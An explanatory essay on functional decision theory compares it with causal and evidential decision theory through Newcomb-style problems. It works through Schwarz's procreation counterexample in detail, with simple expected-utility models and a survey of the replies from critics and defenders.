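# The procreation problem and other counterexamples to functional decision theory

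## Functional decision theory and what it asks an agent to suppose

Functional decision theory (FDT) is an account of what an agent should do given what she believes and wants. Yudkowsky and Soares (2017) proposed it in *Functional Decision Theory* as a rival to the two theories that had long divided philosophers, causal decision theory (CDT) and evidential decision theory (EDT). The three agree in most everyday choices. They disagree when something in the agent's surroundings matches her choice without being caused by it. The usual example is a prediction someone has already made about what she will do.

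Critics of FDT have mostly offered cases in which it seems to give terrible advice. The procreation problem comes from Wolfgang Schwarz's *On Functional Decision Theory* (2018). A man knows that having children would make him miserable, and he has reason to think that his father faced the same choice and followed FDT. If FDT had advised against having children, the man might well not exist, so FDT appears to advise him to have them. In other cases, an FDT agent refuses to pay a blackmailer one dollar and is ruined when her secret comes out, or takes a box that she can see contains a bomb. Whether these cases refute FDT depends largely on what it asks an agent to suppose when she considers each option.

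### Three theories and one formula

Decision theorists give each outcome a number, its utility, for how much the agent wants it. An agent who cannot be sure which outcome will follow multiplies each utility by the probability of that outcome and adds up the products. The sum is the option's expected utility. CDT, EDT and FDT all direct her to the option with the highest sum, but they mean different things by it:

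- **CDT:** choose the act whose causal consequences have the highest expected utility.
- **EDT:** choose the act that, taken as evidence together with everything one knows, gives the highest expected utility. Roughly, this is the act the agent would be gladdest to learn she had performed.
- **FDT:** choose the output that would give the best results if one's decision procedure produced it everywhere it runs.

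A decision procedure, in this sense, is a mathematical function that takes a description of a situation and returns a choice. The same function can run in more than one place, such as an agent's head and a simulation of her.

The philosopher William MacAskill (2019), in *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*, writes the three theories as a single formula in which only one symbol changes. With a star holding the place of that symbol, it is:

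EU(A) = P(S₁ ∗ A) × U(A, S₁) + P(S₂ ∗ A) × U(A, S₂) + …

Here A is an act, S₁, S₂ and so on are the possible states of the world, and U(A, S₁) is the utility of doing A in state S₁. For EDT the star becomes the bar of conditional probability, and P(S | A) is the probability of S given that the agent does A. For CDT it becomes a backslash, and P(S \ A) is the agent's judgement of how far doing A would bring S about. For FDT MacAskill introduces a dagger, and P(S † A) is the probability that S would hold if the algorithm the agent is running were to output A in this situation. He adds that he is not claiming it is clear what this means.

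The three theories use the same utilities and disagree only about the probabilities. Yudkowsky and Soares make the same point with a slightly different formula. On their account, the theories agree about how to value outcomes but disagree about which hypothetical scenario the agent should imagine when she considers an option.

### Newcomb's problem

Newcomb's problem, which Robert Nozick first discussed in print in 1969, remains the standard way to distinguish these theories. In the version Yudkowsky and Soares use, an agent faces two boxes. Box A is transparent and holds $1,000. Box B is opaque and holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. She may take box B alone ("one-boxing") or both boxes ("two-boxing"). A predictor whose past forecasts were right 99% of the time has already forecast her choice and left. The predictor put the million in box B if and only if the forecast was that she would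 one-box. The agent knows all this, and dollars stand for utility.

| | Box B is full | Box B is empty |
|---|---|---|
| One-box | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Two-box | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

A CDT agent reasons that nothing she does now can change the probability p that box B is full. One-boxing is therefore worth p × $1,000,000. Two-boxing is worth p × $1,001,000 + (1 − p) × $1,000, which equals p × $1,000,000 + $1,000. Since two-boxing is worth $1,000 more whatever p is, she takes both boxes. The predictor can follow this reasoning too, so she usually finds box B empty.

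An FDT agent instead considers what her decision procedure returns. The predictor made the forecast by modelling that procedure, so an agent who supposes that it returns "one box" must also suppose that the predictor very probably predicted this. One-boxing is then worth 0.99 × $1,000,000, or $990,000. Two-boxing is worth 0.01 × $1,001,000 + 0.99 × $1,000, or $11,000, so she takes one box.

An EDT agent calculates the same two figures differently. She treats her own act as evidence about what the box contains, and one-boxing is strong evidence that it is full.

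The predictor can be much less accurate than this. With these payoffs, EDT favours one-boxing once her accuracy exceeds 50.05%, and so does FDT, provided that her accuracy comes from modelling the agent's reasoning. Because the threshold is so low, *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two* (Neal, 2026) can describe Newcomb experiments that could be run with present technology, and it argues for two-boxing in them. Neal also notes that fifty-seven years of debate have brought no consensus, which is a reason to doubt that either side's answer is obvious.

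Judged on this problem alone, FDT looks like EDT with a more elaborate justification. The two theories disagree when the act and the outcome are merely correlated. Suppose that smoking is harmless, but a certain lesion causes both cancer and a taste for smoking. An EDT agent abstains, because smoking would be evidence that she has the lesion. CDT and FDT agents smoke, because a lesion does not model anybody's reasoning. Yudkowsky and Soares advise philosophers to drop this old example, because it needs an agent who is ignorant of her own desires.

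FDT's proponents have a better example, XOR Blackmail. An agent hears a rumour that her house has termites, which would cost her $1,000,000. An honest and accurate predictor finds out whether the rumour is true and drafts a letter asking her for $1,000. The predictor sends the letter only if either the rumour is false and she will pay on reading it, or the rumour is true and she will refuse. When the letter arrives, an EDT agent pays, because paying is then proof that she has no termites. CDT and FDT agents refuse.

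Soares explains the FDT agent's refusal in *Decisions are for making bad outcomes inconsistent* (2017), which his employer, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), published as a set of replies to questions. The agent loses the million whenever she has termites, whether her procedure returns "pay" or "refuse". Returning "pay" also loses her $1,000 whenever she does not have termites, so refusing is better. She already has the letter when she makes this comparison, but she does not adjust for having received it.

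### Two calculators doing the same sum

The predictor differs from the lesion because it is linked to the agent by what Yudkowsky and Soares call subjunctive dependence. Two systems are subjunctively dependent when their behaviour depends on the output of the same function, whether or not either causes the other. Their example is a pair of calculators, both working out 6288 + 1048. Anyone who sees 7336 on one display can be fairly sure that the other shows it too. The calculators could be on opposite sides of the universe, built by species that never met, and their displays would still agree because both depend on what the sum is. A faulty circuit would weaken the connection without removing it, and a predictor's imperfection has much the same effect.

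If a calculator in Paris and a calculator in Tokyo both happen to be pink, their colours do not subjunctively depend on each other. Replacing the Paris calculator with a green one would leave the Tokyo one pink, so an FDT agent gives the match no weight. Ordinary causation is a special case of subjunctive dependence. If the Paris calculator had shown a different number, a scribe copying down its answer would have written that number instead.

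The twin prisoner's dilemma replaces the calculators with people. An agent and her exact psychological twin sit in separate rooms, and each must cooperate or defect. If both cooperate, each gets $1,000,000, and if both defect, each gets $1,000. If only one defects, she gets $1,001,000 and the other gets nothing. A CDT agent holds her twin's choice fixed, sees that defecting pays $1,000 more either way, and defects. An FDT agent reasons that the same procedure is running in both rooms and will produce the same choice in each, so she cooperates.

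FDT has the agent suppose a different output of the function, not merely a different act. A CDT agent who imagines two-boxing changes only her own act and whatever it causes. An FDT agent has to carry the change to every place where the function runs. As Schwarz puts it, the question becomes what would be the case if FDT recommended two-boxing, and in that case every FDT agent in history who met the problem would two-box. The change can reach a model that a predictor built yesterday, or a decision that the agent's father made before she was born. The agent doesn't have to believe in backward causation to reason this way, because she is only supposing that the same function gives the same answer wherever it runs.

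The supposition is odd, though, because mathematics determines what a function returns. If FDT in fact returns "one box" for Newcomb's problem, then supposing that it returns "two boxes" is like supposing that 6288 + 1048 is not 7336. Philosophers call supposing something that could not have been true counterpossible supposition. Yudkowsky and Soares admit that nobody has a satisfactory account of how to do it, and critics have pressed them hard on the point. Soares replies, in MIRI's questions and answers, that any deterministic agent who compares options has to imagine at least one thing that cannot happen, since she will take only one of them. He thinks the real issue is which impossibilities to imagine.

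An agent might try a less exotic supposition, such as that she uses a different decision function altogether. Yudkowsky and Soares considered this and found that it didn't help. The predictor models the function the agent really has, so she would still need to imagine that function behaving otherwise. Schwarz asks why she could not simply suppose "I am the kind of agent who chooses A", which is an ordinary claim that might be true or false. A supposition about the agent alone would seem to leave her father's decision unchanged, while one about FDT changes his decision along with hers.

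### When both boxes are transparent

In a variant that Yudkowsky and Soares take from Gary Drescher, box B is transparent as well. The predictor puts the million in box B if and only if she predicts that the agent, on seeing two full boxes, would leave the $1,000 behind. The agent sees that both boxes are full.

CDT and EDT agents both two-box, because the agent can see that two-boxing pays $1,001,000 and one-boxing pays $1,000,000. EDT recommends one-boxing in the standard Newcomb problem, but not here, because the agent's act is no longer evidence of anything she does not already know.

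An FDT agent still takes one box. Let q be the probability that she would take both boxes on seeing box B empty. Suppose first that her procedure returns "one box" for the sight of two full boxes. The predictor foresees this with probability 0.99, and the agent gets the million. With probability 0.01 the predictor errs, box B is empty, and the agent collects $1,000 with probability q. The total is $990,000 + $10q. Suppose instead that her procedure returns "two boxes". With probability 0.01 the predictor errs in her favour and she gets $1,001,000. With probability 0.99 box B is empty and she gets $1,000 with probability q. That comes to $10,010 + $990q. Since an agent who sees an empty box should obviously take the $1,000, q ought to be 1, and the comparison is $990,010 against $11,000. (The paper misprints the $10,010, and in the ordinary problem it gives $999,000 where EDT's figure for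 one-boxing should be $990,000.)

In these calculations, box B has a 0.99 probability of being empty on the supposition that the agent two-boxes, even though she can see that it is full. Under FDT, an observation settles which input the procedure is responding to, here "both boxes full", and the agent then asks what would follow from each output the procedure might return for that input. She does not first rule out the scenarios in which she would have seen something else. FDT can therefore have an agent set aside what she sees, and several of the most troubling counterexamples depend on this feature.

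It also doesn't quite fit the shared formula. U(A, S) is the utility of doing A in state S, but when an FDT agent evaluates "take both on seeing two full boxes", most of the scenarios she imagines are ones where she never sees two full boxes and so never does the act she is evaluating. Schwarz made this complaint about a blackmail case, and recommended that Yudkowsky and Soares stop describing FDT as a view about what would happen if the agent performed an act. MacAskill likewise notes that FDT, strictly speaking, assesses the outputs of algorithms.

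Yudkowsky and Soares grant that one-boxing here looks strange, and answer with Parfit's hitchhiker. An agent is dying in the desert, which is as bad for her as losing $1,000,000. A driver who detects lies with 99% accuracy will take her to the city only if the driver predicts that the agent will pay $1,000 on arrival. The driver will have no way to collect the money. Many people say the agent should still pay once she is safe in the city. The driver, like the predictor with the transparent boxes, provides something worth $1,000,000 if and only if she predicts that the agent will give up $1,000 after receiving it. Yudkowsky and Soares add that CDT and EDT agents would themselves commit in advance to one-boxing if given the chance. They also claim that FDT agents end up richer overall, which their critics dispute.

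### Updateless decision theory

The idea of choosing without first updating on one's observations is older than FDT. In *Towards a New Decision Theory*, Wei Dai (2009) imagined the agent as a program that takes its memories and sensory data as input and returns an output. For each possible output, the program computes what would follow in every program that runs it or something logically equivalent. It never explicitly updates its probabilities on the input.

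Dai's proposal grew into updateless decision theory (UDT), a close relative of FDT. In UDT, the agent picks the policy with the highest expected utility according to her prior, meaning the probabilities she assigns before making the observations that the problem describes. A policy is a rule that specifies what to do in each situation she might observe.

Dai applied the proposal to a case known as counterfactual mugging. A predictor tosses a fair coin. On heads, it asks the agent for $100. On tails, it gives her $10,000 if it predicts that she would have paid on heads. The coin lands heads, so paying now would cost her $100 and gain her nothing. A UDT agent pays anyway, because she evaluates policies by their expected value under her prior probabilities. If the predictor is reliable, a policy of paying is worth ½ × $10,000 − ½ × $100, or $4,950, and a policy of refusing is worth nothing.

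Even people who like both UDT and FDT disagree somewhat about how the two relate. In the *MIRI/OP exchange about decision theory*, a conversation between researchers at MIRI and the funder Open Philanthropy, Scott Garrabrant separates three issues: whether an agent should identify with her algorithm or her body, whether she should use conditional probabilities or something more like causal ones, and whether she should update on what she observes. Garrabrant takes FDT to be mainly about the algorithm. Rob Bensinger says that the FDT of the 2017 paper was also meant to be updateless and to cover the whole family of UDT-like views. Abram Demski, another participant, thinks that FDT may or may not be updateless. In the paper, the agent compares outputs for a single observation, but a footnote describes a version that compares whole policies as preferable. The paper's formula does give the updateless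 answer when the boxes are transparent.

### How the dispute began

Schwarz refereed Yudkowsky and Soares's paper on FDT for a philosophy journal and recommended letting them resubmit it after major revisions. The editors rejected it, and in 2018 he published his comments, which included the procreation problem. MacAskill published a critique in 2019 that added the bomb case.

A new round of debate began in June 2026, when the blogger Bentham's Bulldog argued in *Functional Decision Theory: Not Even Wrong, Also Wrong* that FDT is too vague to yield verdicts and that the verdicts people draw from it are absurd. Replies in July included *Pragmatic FDT and predictors as game theory*, which rebuilds the theory without counterpossible supposition, and *Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as commitment*, which keeps FDT's verdicts but treats them as honouring a general commitment made beforehand.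 By 20 July the debate had also prompted *Stop doing decision theory without metaphysics*, a self-described rant against conducting these debates without metaphysics.

### What a counterexample can do

To give a counterexample, a critic describes a case, works out what the theory recommends in it, and argues that this recommendation conflicts with something that seems more certain than the theory. A defender may reply that the theory doesn't recommend this, or that the case is incoherent or rigged. If those replies fail, the defender can still accept the recommendation and give up whatever it conflicts with.

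Some counterexamples to functional decision theory rest only on an intuition about the case. Schwarz thinks it insane to refuse a blackmailer one dollar when exposure would mean ruin. Yudkowsky and Soares think it irrational to pay, and Schwarz concedes that neither side can prove its judgement "from neutral premises". His example therefore gives readers who don't share his intuition no reason to change their minds. Yudkowsky and Soares also have some reason to distrust intuitions here, because people who would pay the driver in Parfit's hitchhiker but take both boxes in the transparent Newcomb problem are answering two structurally identical problems differently.

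MacAskill therefore appeals to a general principle, which he calls Guaranteed Payoffs: an agent who is certain of the state of the world and of each act's payoff should choose the act with the highest payoff. This principle is harder to dismiss because it does not involve predictors and it fits a great many undisputed choices, such as taking a $100 bill over a $1 bill. The FDT agent who leaves $1,000 in a transparent box violates it. Her defender has to explain why certainty about the payoffs settles every ordinary choice but not this one.

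Keeping the principle also has a drawback. Once the hitchhiker has reached the city, she is certain of her situation, and paying the driver would only lose her $1,000. If she cares only about money and survival, then by Guaranteed Payoffs she should not pay, and a driver who can tell this from her face will leave her in the desert. Anyone who thinks this hitchhiker should pay has already rejected the principle, regardless of the bomb and blackmail cases.

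## The procreation problem worked through

In Parfit's hitchhiker, the driver rescues the agent because the driver can tell that she will pay. The agent in the procreation problem owes his existence to his father's decision to have a child, but his father could not have known anything about him when making that decision.

In a case Schwarz calls Procreation, a man is wondering whether to procreate. He knows for sure that doing so would make him miserable, but he also has "reason to believe" that his father faced exactly the same choice and followed FDT. If FDT were to recommend against procreating, there would be "a significant probability that I wouldn't exist", and the man highly values existing, even miserably. It would therefore be better for him if FDT recommended procreating, and Schwarz concludes that it does.

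The story contains no predictor and no simulation. The father had his child long ago, and nothing the son does now will undo that. In a later forum comment, Schwarz calls FDT's recommendation here insane and bets that most people would share his intuition. He cites no survey, but his guess about people's intuitions seems likely to be right.

### The argument in steps

Schwarz can stipulate some of the steps because they are part of the story, but the others are claims about FDT, which a defender can contest.

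1. **Stipulated:** The son is certain that he will be miserable if he has a child and will have a good life if he does not.
2. **Stipulated:** He has reason to believe that his father faced the same choice and followed FDT.
3. **Stipulated:** He prefers a good life to a miserable one, and a miserable life to never having existed.
4. **Stipulated, though only implicitly:** He follows FDT himself and knows that he does.
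5. **Claim about FDT:** To evaluate an option, he must suppose that FDT recommends it to everyone who faces this choice, and ask how things would then be for him.
6. **Claim about FDT:** If he supposes that FDT recommends refusing, he must also suppose that his father probably refused, in which case he himself would never have existed.
7. **Claim about FDT:** He may not dismiss that scenario on the grounds that he does exist.
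8. **Conclusion:** Things go better for him on the supposition that FDT recommends procreating, so FDT recommends procreating.

Yudkowsky and Soares's account of FDT gives step 5 good support. Their FDT agent imagines a change in a type of act, not just in the particular act she is about to perform. Near the end of their paper she asks, "What would the entire universe look like if the FDT algorithm behaved differently?" When the son asks this question, the universe he imagines includes his father.

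For step 6, Schwarz can appeal to *Cheating Death in Damascus* (Levinstein and Soares 2020), which presents the version of FDT published in a philosophy journal. The paper treats separate implementations of the same function as having identical results, even in counterfactual scenarios. So if father and son both implement FDT, the son cannot suppose that they get different answers.

This holds only if the function receives the same input both times. FDT takes in an agent's beliefs, preferences and observations, and a father's will never match his son's in every detail. Schwarz himself raises this difficulty as a general objection to FDT. Suppose an agent imagines FDT giving a different output for one problem. She then has to decide whether its output for a second, slightly different problem changes too. If the second output stays the same, the father's choice may not change, and step 6 fails.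 If it changes, FDT will sometimes recommend an act because of the advantages of a different act in a different problem. Schwarz stipulates that the father faced the "exact same choice" to avoid this difficulty in Procreation, but some defenders of FDT reply that the two choices cannot be the same, since the father had a father too.

Step 7 uses the same reasoning as the transparent boxes problem, where the agent imagines an empty box while looking at a full one. Not everyone accepts that an agent can reason this way about his own existence.

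### How sure the son has to be

Even with all seven steps, the conclusion does not quite follow, because a "significant" probability of never having existed might be too small to outweigh the difference between a good life and a miserable one. Schwarz gives no figures, so the model below is this report's reconstruction.

Suppose never existing is worth 0, a miserable life is worth m, and a good life is worth h, where 0 < m < h. Let q be the son's credence that his father's choice varies with the output of the son's decision procedure. With probability 1 − q, the son exists regardless of that output.

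| Output the son supposes | Father's choice varies with it (probability q) | Son exists anyway (probability 1 − q) | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Procreate | m | m | m |
| Refuse | 0 | h | (1 − q)h |

FDT recommends procreating when m is greater than (1 − q)h, or equivalently when q is greater than 1 − m/h. If h is 100, m is 60 and q is 0.9, procreating is worth 60 and refusing is worth 10. The two options are equally good at q = 0.4, and below that FDT recommends staying childless.

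The expression 1 − m/h is also the share of a good life's value that the son loses by having a child, so FDT recommends having one only if q is larger than that share. This makes it hard to build a case in which the advice is clearly terrible and FDT clearly gives it. If a miserable life is worth only 10, the advice is terrible, but FDT gives it only if q is above 0.9. If a miserable life is worth 95, a q of just over 0.05 is enough, but the son loses little by following the advice. If he would rather never have existed than be miserable, FDT never recommends procreating. The case therefore depends on Schwarz's stipulation that the son highly values even a miserable existence.

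The model leaves out fathers who would have refused to procreate regardless of what FDT recommended. In those scenarios the son gets 0 on either supposition, so including them would only lower the value of q at which FDT recommends procreating.

The blogger Heighn, who defends FDT, had already put dollar figures on the case in *Defending Functional Decision Theory*. A life without children is worth $1,000,000 and a life with them $100,000, and the son exists with probability 0.99 if he procreates and 0.01 if he does not. An FDT agent values procreating at $99,000 and refusing at $10,000, so he procreates. A CDT agent compares $100,000 with $1,000,000 and refuses. (The post gives the CDT agent's advantage as $990,000, but its own figures imply $901,000.) Heighn's model differs slightly from the one above because the 1% error applies to both choices, so even a son who supposes that FDT recommends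 procreating has a small chance of never having existed. The lesson about confidence is still much the same, since with these payoffs FDT recommends procreating only if the probability is above about 91%.

A son might struggle to be that sure, because his father must have faced the same choice, followed FDT in making it, and followed it correctly. If the son gives each of these an 80% chance, assuming in each case that the earlier ones hold, q is about 0.51. That is high enough for FDT to recommend procreating when a miserable life is worth 60, but far too low when it is worth 10. At 70% each, q is about 0.34 and FDT recommends refusing in both cases. One reader raised this doubt in reply to Heighn's *The omnizoid—Heighn FDT Debate #1*, suggesting that the father might have made a mistake and asking how closely the two men's decisions are correlated. The doubt is reasonable, but it doesn't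 defeat the counterexample, because Schwarz can stipulate a son with better evidence about his father.

Schwarz remarks in passing that the son's existence is itself a little evidence that his father followed FDT, since someone following FDT would have procreated. Suppose the son began by thinking it 50% likely that his father followed FDT, and thinks that fathers in this position who don't follow FDT procreate half the time. Learning that his father procreated should raise the 50% to about 67%. If he thinks those other fathers procreate 90% of the time, it should rise only to about 53%. Schwarz is assuming here that FDT recommends procreating, so his remark cannot help to establish that. It is also unclear whether the extra confidence should raise q, because an FDT agent can believe what his observations support without using them when he compares outputs, as the agent with the transparent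 boxes does.

A more radical worry is that q has no correct value. The son already knows what his father did. His credence concerns what his father would have done if a mathematical function had returned something other than what it returns. Bentham's Bulldog argues that nothing could settle how another person's algorithm, even a brother's, would differ in that impossible situation. If so, step 6 is neither true nor false, and FDT gives the son no advice at all. That would be a serious fault in FDT, but Schwarz's counterexample would also fail, because it requires FDT to give the son bad advice. Defenders who want FDT to recommend cooperating with a psychological twin can't easily reply this way. That recommendation requires a fact about what the twin would do if the function returned something else, and a father who followed the same theory in the same situation is not obviously different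 from the twin.

### CDT and EDT

Schwarz describes Procreation as straightforward for both of FDT's rivals. A CDT agent knows that nothing he does now can affect his father's decision. He exists either way, so he compares 100 for staying childless with 60 for having a child, and stays childless.

An EDT agent assigns the same two values to the options. The son already knows that he exists, so evidence about how his father reasoned doesn't change the value of either option to him. This holds even if refusing to procreate is evidence that his father did not follow FDT. FDT therefore disagrees with both CDT and EDT here, as it does in the transparent boxes problem.

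MacAskill's principle of Guaranteed Payoffs also appears to rule out procreating, because the son is certain how each of his options would turn out, even if he is unsure which theory his father followed. The objection therefore need not rest on intuition alone.

### A father's decision and a son's disposition

Schwarz introduces Procreation just after conceding that people who are known to follow FDT will face less blackmail, and so in one sense do better. He thinks it reasonable to count such effects as long as they are "consequences of the agent's own decision-making dispositions". That would be the right approach for an engineer building an agent to get as much utility as possible over its lifetime. But he objects that FDT also counts effects that have nothing to do with the agent's own dispositions.

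The father did not examine his son's character before deciding to have him. He applied FDT to his own situation. An engineer who could choose the son's decision theory, and nobody else's, would have no reason to choose FDT. With the figures used above, and assuming that the father's choice settles whether the son exists, the possibilities are:

| | Son follows FDT | Son follows CDT |
|---|---|---|
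| Father followed FDT | Exists, miserable: 60 | Exists, childless: 100 |
| Father followed CDT | Never exists: 0 | Never exists: 0 |

The son already exists, so his decision theory affects only how well he lives. He has good reason to be glad that his father followed FDT, but no evident reason to follow it himself. If he follows CDT, he benefits from his father's choice without making the same sacrifice.

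Schwarz concludes, "In Procreation, FDT agents have a much worse life than CDT agents." Heighn grants that this is "strictly true" but objects that the comparison is unfair, because the story specifies a father who follows FDT. In *Contra Heighn Contra Me Contra Functional Decision Theory*, the blogger omnizoid points out that the son could do better by following CDT and keeping "the free value of remaining child-free". Heighn's objection is about how to compare decision theories, and it does not show that a son who wants a good life has any reason to have the child.

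This weakens what is usually the best defence of FDT's odder recommendations. When a critic objects that an FDT agent leaves $1,000 in a transparent box, a defender can answer that such agents end up far richer on average. No similar answer is available in Procreation, because among the sons of FDT fathers, those who follow FDT average 60 and those who follow CDT average 100. Schwarz wrote in 2019, in the comments under his post, that he could not see "a meaningful statistical sense" in which FDT agents do better in this case. Heighn can produce such a sense only by changing the case so that every son shares his father's theory, as in the variant Procreation*.

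In the procreation problem, as in the twin prisoner's dilemma, an agent's outcome depends on what somebody else's reasoning produces. *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* (2023) describes FDT as a version of CDT in which the agent chooses a decision rule instead of an act, and the relevant kind of causation is logical instead of physical. Choosing a rule is not enough to make the twins cooperate, because one twin's rule has no physical influence on the other's. They also need logical causation, as does Schwarz's son if he is to treat his father's choice as depending on his own. The transparent boxes problem does not require logical causation, because the predictor responds to the agent's own rule.

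The son knows how the other person chose, whereas the twin in the prisoner's dilemma must decide without knowing whether her counterpart cooperated. Procreation combines the twin's dependence on another person's reasoning with the transparent-box agent's knowledge that the benefit has already arrived. An FDT agent in the son's position gives up something valuable for a result that he already has and that his own character did not help bring about.

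Yudkowsky and Soares have a more attractive example of a group that follows FDT. Ten agents must each decide whether to spend $1,000 to get to a voting booth, and each will receive $1,000,000 if and only if all ten vote. If they all follow CDT and know it, each may stay at home because she has no reason to expect the others to vote. FDT agents vote, since each expects the others to reason as she does. But nobody can benefit from the others' votes without casting her own. Even a CDT agent will vote once she is confident that the other nine will, because staying at home would lose her the million. In Procreation, the father's decision to procreate was enough by itself to secure the son's existence, so the voting example gives the son no reason to procreate too.

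### A narrower supposition

A defender could try to save the son by giving up step 5. In *Counterpossibles, Functional Decision Theory, and Artificial Agents*, Kocurek distinguishes two ways to understand the supposition that "my decision algorithm" returns a certain choice. It can mean that the specific function the agent actually uses returns the choice, or that whatever algorithm she uses returns it, which leaves open that she might have used a different one. The second supposition is close to the one Schwarz proposed, which concerns only what kind of agent she is.

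On the second reading, the son can imagine that he is a CDT agent with an FDT father in order to suppose that his algorithm recommends refusing. He then exists either way, so he compares 100 with 60 and refuses.

Kocurek argues that the second supposition still gives FDT's defenders most of what they want, including one-boxing in Newcomb's problem. It also suits most people better, because few know exactly which algorithm they use. The first supposition suits an agent that is certain of its algorithm, such as an artificial agent with access to its own source code. Kocurek suggests that FDT's advocates have agents like this in mind, since they so often discuss what FDT itself recommends. Schwarz's son is such an agent by step 4, because he is certain that he follows FDT. If he were less sure, supposing that his algorithm returned "refuse" might suggest to him that he followed a different one.

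Anyone who adopts the narrower supposition to avoid Procreation would probably need another argument for cooperating in the twin prisoner's dilemma. An agent who imagines only that she uses a different algorithm has no obvious reason to imagine that her twin does too. Yudkowsky and Soares open their paper with this dilemma, and cooperation in it is one of the main attractions of their theory.

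## Does the father face the same choice?

FDT supposedly advises the son to have a child because the same reasoning led his father to have him. But having children would have made the father miserable too, so he also needed a reason to have a child. He had the son's reason only if his own existence had depended on a decision his own parent made using FDT. Some of FDT's defenders think this makes the story impossible. Heighn thinks the story is possible but rigged, and would fix it by giving a son who follows CDT a father who does too.

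### Back to a founder

A commenter called James told Schwarz in October 2022 that the case is impossible. James wrote that the son has an argument for procreating but the father in the story has no matching one, because the father's existence "does not depend on the choice the way yours does". An FDT father would therefore have refused, and the son would not exist. If the son does exist, something about the father's choice must have been different, and James held that any such difference would break the link between the two decisions.

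In January 2019, a commenter posting as artifax had extended the same argument to earlier generations. If the father had the son's reason because the grandfather followed FDT, then the grandfather needed that reason too, as did everyone before him. No family goes back forever, so the line must begin with a founder whose existence did not depend on FDT. The founder sees that children would make him miserable and has none, so the later generations never exist. The commenter concluded that "No FDT agent can ever face this problem", and that nobody designing an agent needs to prepare it for the problem.

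The same comment contains a shorter, less successful argument. Suppose the father is certain to procreate if and only if the son does. The son can then prove that if he refuses, he does not exist, which favours procreating. But he knows that he exists, and in formal logic a conditional with a true second half is true whatever its first half. So he can also prove that if he refuses, he does exist, which favours refusing. Artifax concludes that the son's world is inconsistent. But the condition is satisfied in a world where father and son both have children. The two proofs show only that the son cannot deliberate using the "if" of formal logic, and Yudkowsky and Soares never suggested that he should.

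Schwarz told one commenter, artifax, that all his cases were "non-deterministic", so a CDT agent can do better in them without anything impossible happening. He told the other, James, that he had never said the father faced the same choice, only that the son has reason to believe it. He added that he was willing to be corrected, but only by a proper application of FDT.

Retreating to "reason to believe" is not enough by itself. A son clever enough to follow FDT can also follow artifax's argument, and if it proved that no father could have been in the son's position, he would have no reason to believe that his own father was. But the argument proves only that not every man in the family can have had a father in that position. The founder can still believe, mistakenly but on the same evidence as everyone after him, that his father followed FDT. His decision procedure then receives the same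 input as his son's and returns the same answer. James was therefore wrong to think that any difference between the two men's situations would break the link between their choices, because a difference that neither man can detect leaves it intact.

The founder's existence needs no special explanation, because his father did not use FDT to decide whether to have children. His father may have liked children, or had one by accident. Yudkowsky and Soares's paper dates from 2017, so any adult who has read it can be fairly sure of being a founder, but a counterexample does not have to be about anyone now alive.

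### Three generations

In a three-generation version of the problem, a founder, his son and his grandson each follow FDT if they exist. As before, a good life without children is worth 100, a miserable life with them is worth 60, and never existing is worth 0. The grandson's children, if he has any, never decide whether to have children, and the sums below exclude them.

Suppose that each man knows his place in the line. The founder's existence does not depend on what FDT recommends, so he compares 100 with 60 and refuses. Suppose he has a son by accident anyway. The founder ran the same procedure as his son, but never with the input "you are second in line". The son can therefore suppose a different output for that input without supposing that the founder behaved differently, so he too compares 100 with 60 and refuses. A grandson born by another accident would reason the same way about his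 own father.

FDT then gives the same answer as CDT in every generation, so the case is no longer a counterexample. The son and the grandson each have a father who followed FDT but did not face the same choice as his child. A critic could insist that the three inputs are so alike that changing one output should change the others. But FDT comes with no rule for deciding this, as Schwarz complained, so the critic would have to supply one.

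Suppose none of the three men can tell which he is, so all three have the same input and get the same output. Let f be the chance that a given man is the founder, before he counts his own existence as evidence. If the output is "procreate", he exists and is miserable whichever man he is, which is worth m. If the output is "refuse", he has a good life if he is the founder and never exists otherwise, which is worth f × h. FDT recommends procreating when m is greater than f × h, so f replaces the 1 − q of the earlier model. If he is equally likely to be any of the three, f is ⅓. Refusing is then worth about 33 and procreating 60, so FDT recommends that all three procreate.

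The counterexample therefore still works, but only in a mild form. If a miserable life is worth only 10, refusing is still worth about 33, and FDT sensibly recommends it. For FDT to recommend a life worth 10 over a life worth 100, f must be below 0.1. If every place in the line is equally likely, that requires more than ten men, or in general more than h/m men.

The length of the line also limits how confident its members can reasonably be. If ten men in a row all believe that their fathers faced this choice and followed FDT, nine of them are right. A man who knows that he belongs to such a line, but not where, should be 90% confident. He could reasonably be certain only if the line had no first man. So the regress rules out a family in which everyone is rightly certain about his father, but Schwarz never required one, and the regress still allows sons who are very confident and usually right.

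The calculation depends on fixing f in advance. Suppose a man counted his existence as evidence while considering "refuse". If the procedure returns "refuse", only the founder is ever born, so he would conclude that he is the founder. Refusing would then be worth 100, and he would refuse. Uncertainty about his generation leads him to procreate only if he also ignores the fact that he is alive, as Schwarz's argument already required.

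As a fallback, artifax accepts all this but argues that even if the father's choice only probably matches the son's, following FDT still makes the son more likely to exist, which artifax counts as a win for FDT. This is a claim about how to evaluate decision theories rather than an objection to Schwarz's story, and Heighn makes a similar claim at greater length.

### A father for each theory

An unsigned comment from January 2022, under Schwarz's post, argues that Procreation is two problems. A CDT son chooses between a good life and a bad one, while an FDT son chooses between a bad life and no life, so it is no surprise that the CDT son ends up better off. In *Defending Functional Decision Theory*, Heighn generalises this objection, arguing that a problem meant to compare two theories should at least give both the same payoffs and probabilities. On this view, using Procreation against FDT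 is like criticising CDT because EDT earns more in Newcomb's problem than CDT earns in Parfit's hitchhiker.

Whether Procreation breaks the rule depends on how one describes the payoffs. Both sons exist, and either would have a good life if he refused to procreate and a miserable one if he procreated. An FDT son who reasoned wrongly and stayed childless would still exist and would get 100, just like the CDT son. "No life at all" is among his options only if one evaluates them by FDT's method of supposition. Schwarz is attacking that method, so the complaint assumes part of what is in dispute.

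Heighn also offers a reversed version, ProcreationCDT, in which the father followed CDT, to show that the same trick works against CDT. According to Heighn, FDT sons stay childless and live happily, while CDT sons never exist. But a father who followed CDT would have refused to have a child, so neither son would exist. If he had a child by mistake, both sons would exist, refuse to have children, and get 100. To make the FDT son do better, Heighn has to let the CDT son's reasoning determine whether he was born while assuming that the FDT son was born.

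Omnizoid does not press this point in *Contra Heighn Contra Me Contra Functional Decision Theory*. Omnizoid grants that one can "gerrymander" a scenario against any decision theory, and replies that such theories are about what is rational, not what will make one's life go best. That may be right, but CDT's supporters have nothing to explain away in ProcreationCDT.

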